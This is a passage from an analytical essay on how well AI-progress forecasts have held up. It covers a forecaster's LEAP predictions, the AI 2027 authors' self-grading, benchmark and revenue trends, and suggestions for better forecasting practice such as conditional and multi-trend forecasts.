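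His formal forecasts for LEAP were higher than most of the panel's but still too low on benchmarks. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but they had passed that score a year earlier. For the five forecasts he counts, three results fell within his stated ranges and two were far above them.

Todd's main explanation is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast about halfway between the two. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the older pace was a little under 8 points a year and the newer one about 15. Someone who thought them equally likely would expect a gain of about 23 points over two years. The actual gain would be about 16 points at the older pace or 30 at the newer one, so the forecast would be off by about 7 points either way.

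Forecasting a rate between the slower and faster trends was reasonable given what he knew. He was right about all four inputs but couldn't derive the rate of progress from them, because all four could continue under either trend. To choose between the trends, he needed to know how much of the recent gain came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, which he couldn't determine from the benchmark record. He also made the same compromise on many questions, so when the faster trend continued, many of his forecasts were too low for the same reason. A separate forecast for each trend, with a probability attached, would have described his uncertainty better than a single number in between.

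Todd also made the simpler mistake of thinking about scores in percentage points. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% in one period should go from 10% to 20% in a later period of the same length, not from 10% to 12%. This works only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 6 hours, close to the 5.8 hours that the trend since 2023 gives. He considers the forecast on track, although the question hasn't resolved.

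### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* makes enough dated predictions that its authors can measure how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario. They never meant every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Todd describes the finished scenario as the authors' single most likely path, which was faster than their median, so somewhat slower progress wouldn't contradict their views.

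In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slower measures. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

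The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58–66%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they see compute as less central than capabilities. That is a fair reason, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the method before seeing the results.

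They report that progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure covers only the early part of the central trajectory, which steepens and reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from 3 hours 6 minutes in May, the horizon would have to double roughly every six and a half weeks.

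In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the grade to 70–90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable because the group had removed its older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores and late-2025 compute. Some of the increase may therefore come from dropping slow results such as SWE-bench. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. The group's largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become with the public. The group also acknowledges that the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

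The authors publish their calculations, so others can redo them. But they chose the measures, decided which predictions to drop and supplied some of the data. For example, they find that reality is behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up research, mainly because they have lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. An outside grader could have estimated that speed-up differently and reached another score.

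### What such a short record can show

The forecasts are not fully independent, because the same few models determined most of the results. A single strong release could make a dozen forecasts too low. If the errors on ten questions had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the ten would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent questions.

The choice of questions also matters. Survey designers prefer benchmarks that are still difficult but where scores have begun to rise, because forecasts of a score stuck at zero or close to 100% are not very informative. Such benchmarks are often about to enter the steep part of their S-curve, where people who think in percentage points will underestimate progress. On questions about the rest of society, by contrast, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and the AI Digest group's forecast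 was too high. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Some individuals also expected far too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it judges mostly false. It also lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year, but none did. Todd finds that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

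Most errors in the benchmark and revenue forecasts were underestimates. Forecasters may have a lasting bias against fast progress, or they may have made one shared mistake about whether the post-2024 trend would continue. The 2022 tournament gives some support to the first explanation, because its participants also forecast too low, before that trend began. Adding a fixed correction to every future forecast would still be risky, because it would make the forecasts worse if the trend broke, which is when accuracy would matter most.

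The clearest result is that judgement not tied to a trend did badly. On the tournament's resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Most of those questions weren't about AI, and the algorithm had an easy test because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But the panel's time-horizon forecasts support the same conclusion, since any of METR's three trends would have given a higher number than the panel's median.

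Simple trends fitted to recent data have therefore done best over one or two years, though we know only in hindsight that recent data were the right choice. A trend fitted to the whole record in early 2025 would also have underestimated progress. Models that project each input separately have rarely been tested. The AI Futures Model failed an important test in November 2026, when METR estimated a larger speed-up from AI than the model had predicted was likely. But these models should have their greatest advantage when progress in one input slows and progress in the others does not, and no resolved forecast has covered such a period.

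The record doesn't support adjusting a model's forecast by instinct either. When *AI 2027* came out, its timelines model had a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. But by November he and his colleagues expected an even more capable system, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027 unless companies or governments slowed down.

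### Better forecasting practice

A forecaster can't know which period of past data will match the future, so it is better to publish fits to several periods and give each a probability, with reasons. For METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026, fits to three periods gave forecasts of 3.7, 5.8 and 11 hours.

Forecasts should also name the inputs they assume, because an unconditional forecast mixes errors about compute with errors about its effect on capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. A forecaster could give one number if this continues and another if growth slows to twofold. If growth does slow, we can still score the second forecast and learn which of the two errors the forecaster made.

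Another reason to ask conditional questions, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that policymakers need to know how their own choices would change the outcome. Forecasters have begun making conditional forecasts. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI progress would become if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government-imposed slowdown therefore wouldn't count against its forecast.

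Combining forecasts helps if their errors differ. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The AI Futures Project also combines methods. It weights three projections, which are based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed-up. In August the three projections gave similar dates for full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same people had guessed the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced the guesses. A trend fit, a survey of outside experts and a company's internal data would make a better combination, because they are less likely to have the same errors.

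Forecasters should say in advance what would convince them that a trend has ended. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Forecasters who expect fast progress should likewise name signs of a slowdown. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 167 in September 2026. By September 2027, it would reach 182 at the faster rate of 15 points a year, or about 175 at the pre-2024 rate. A forecaster could commit to dropping the faster trend if the best score is below 178 that month.

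Sarma and colleagues warn that annual reviews may be too slow if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s. But after six months the two trends would be only about 3.5 points apart, and one unusually good or bad release could hide the difference. Changes in inputs may give earlier warning. If chip deliveries fell, or companies stopped increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning, a forecaster could give more weight to the slower trend before scores changed.
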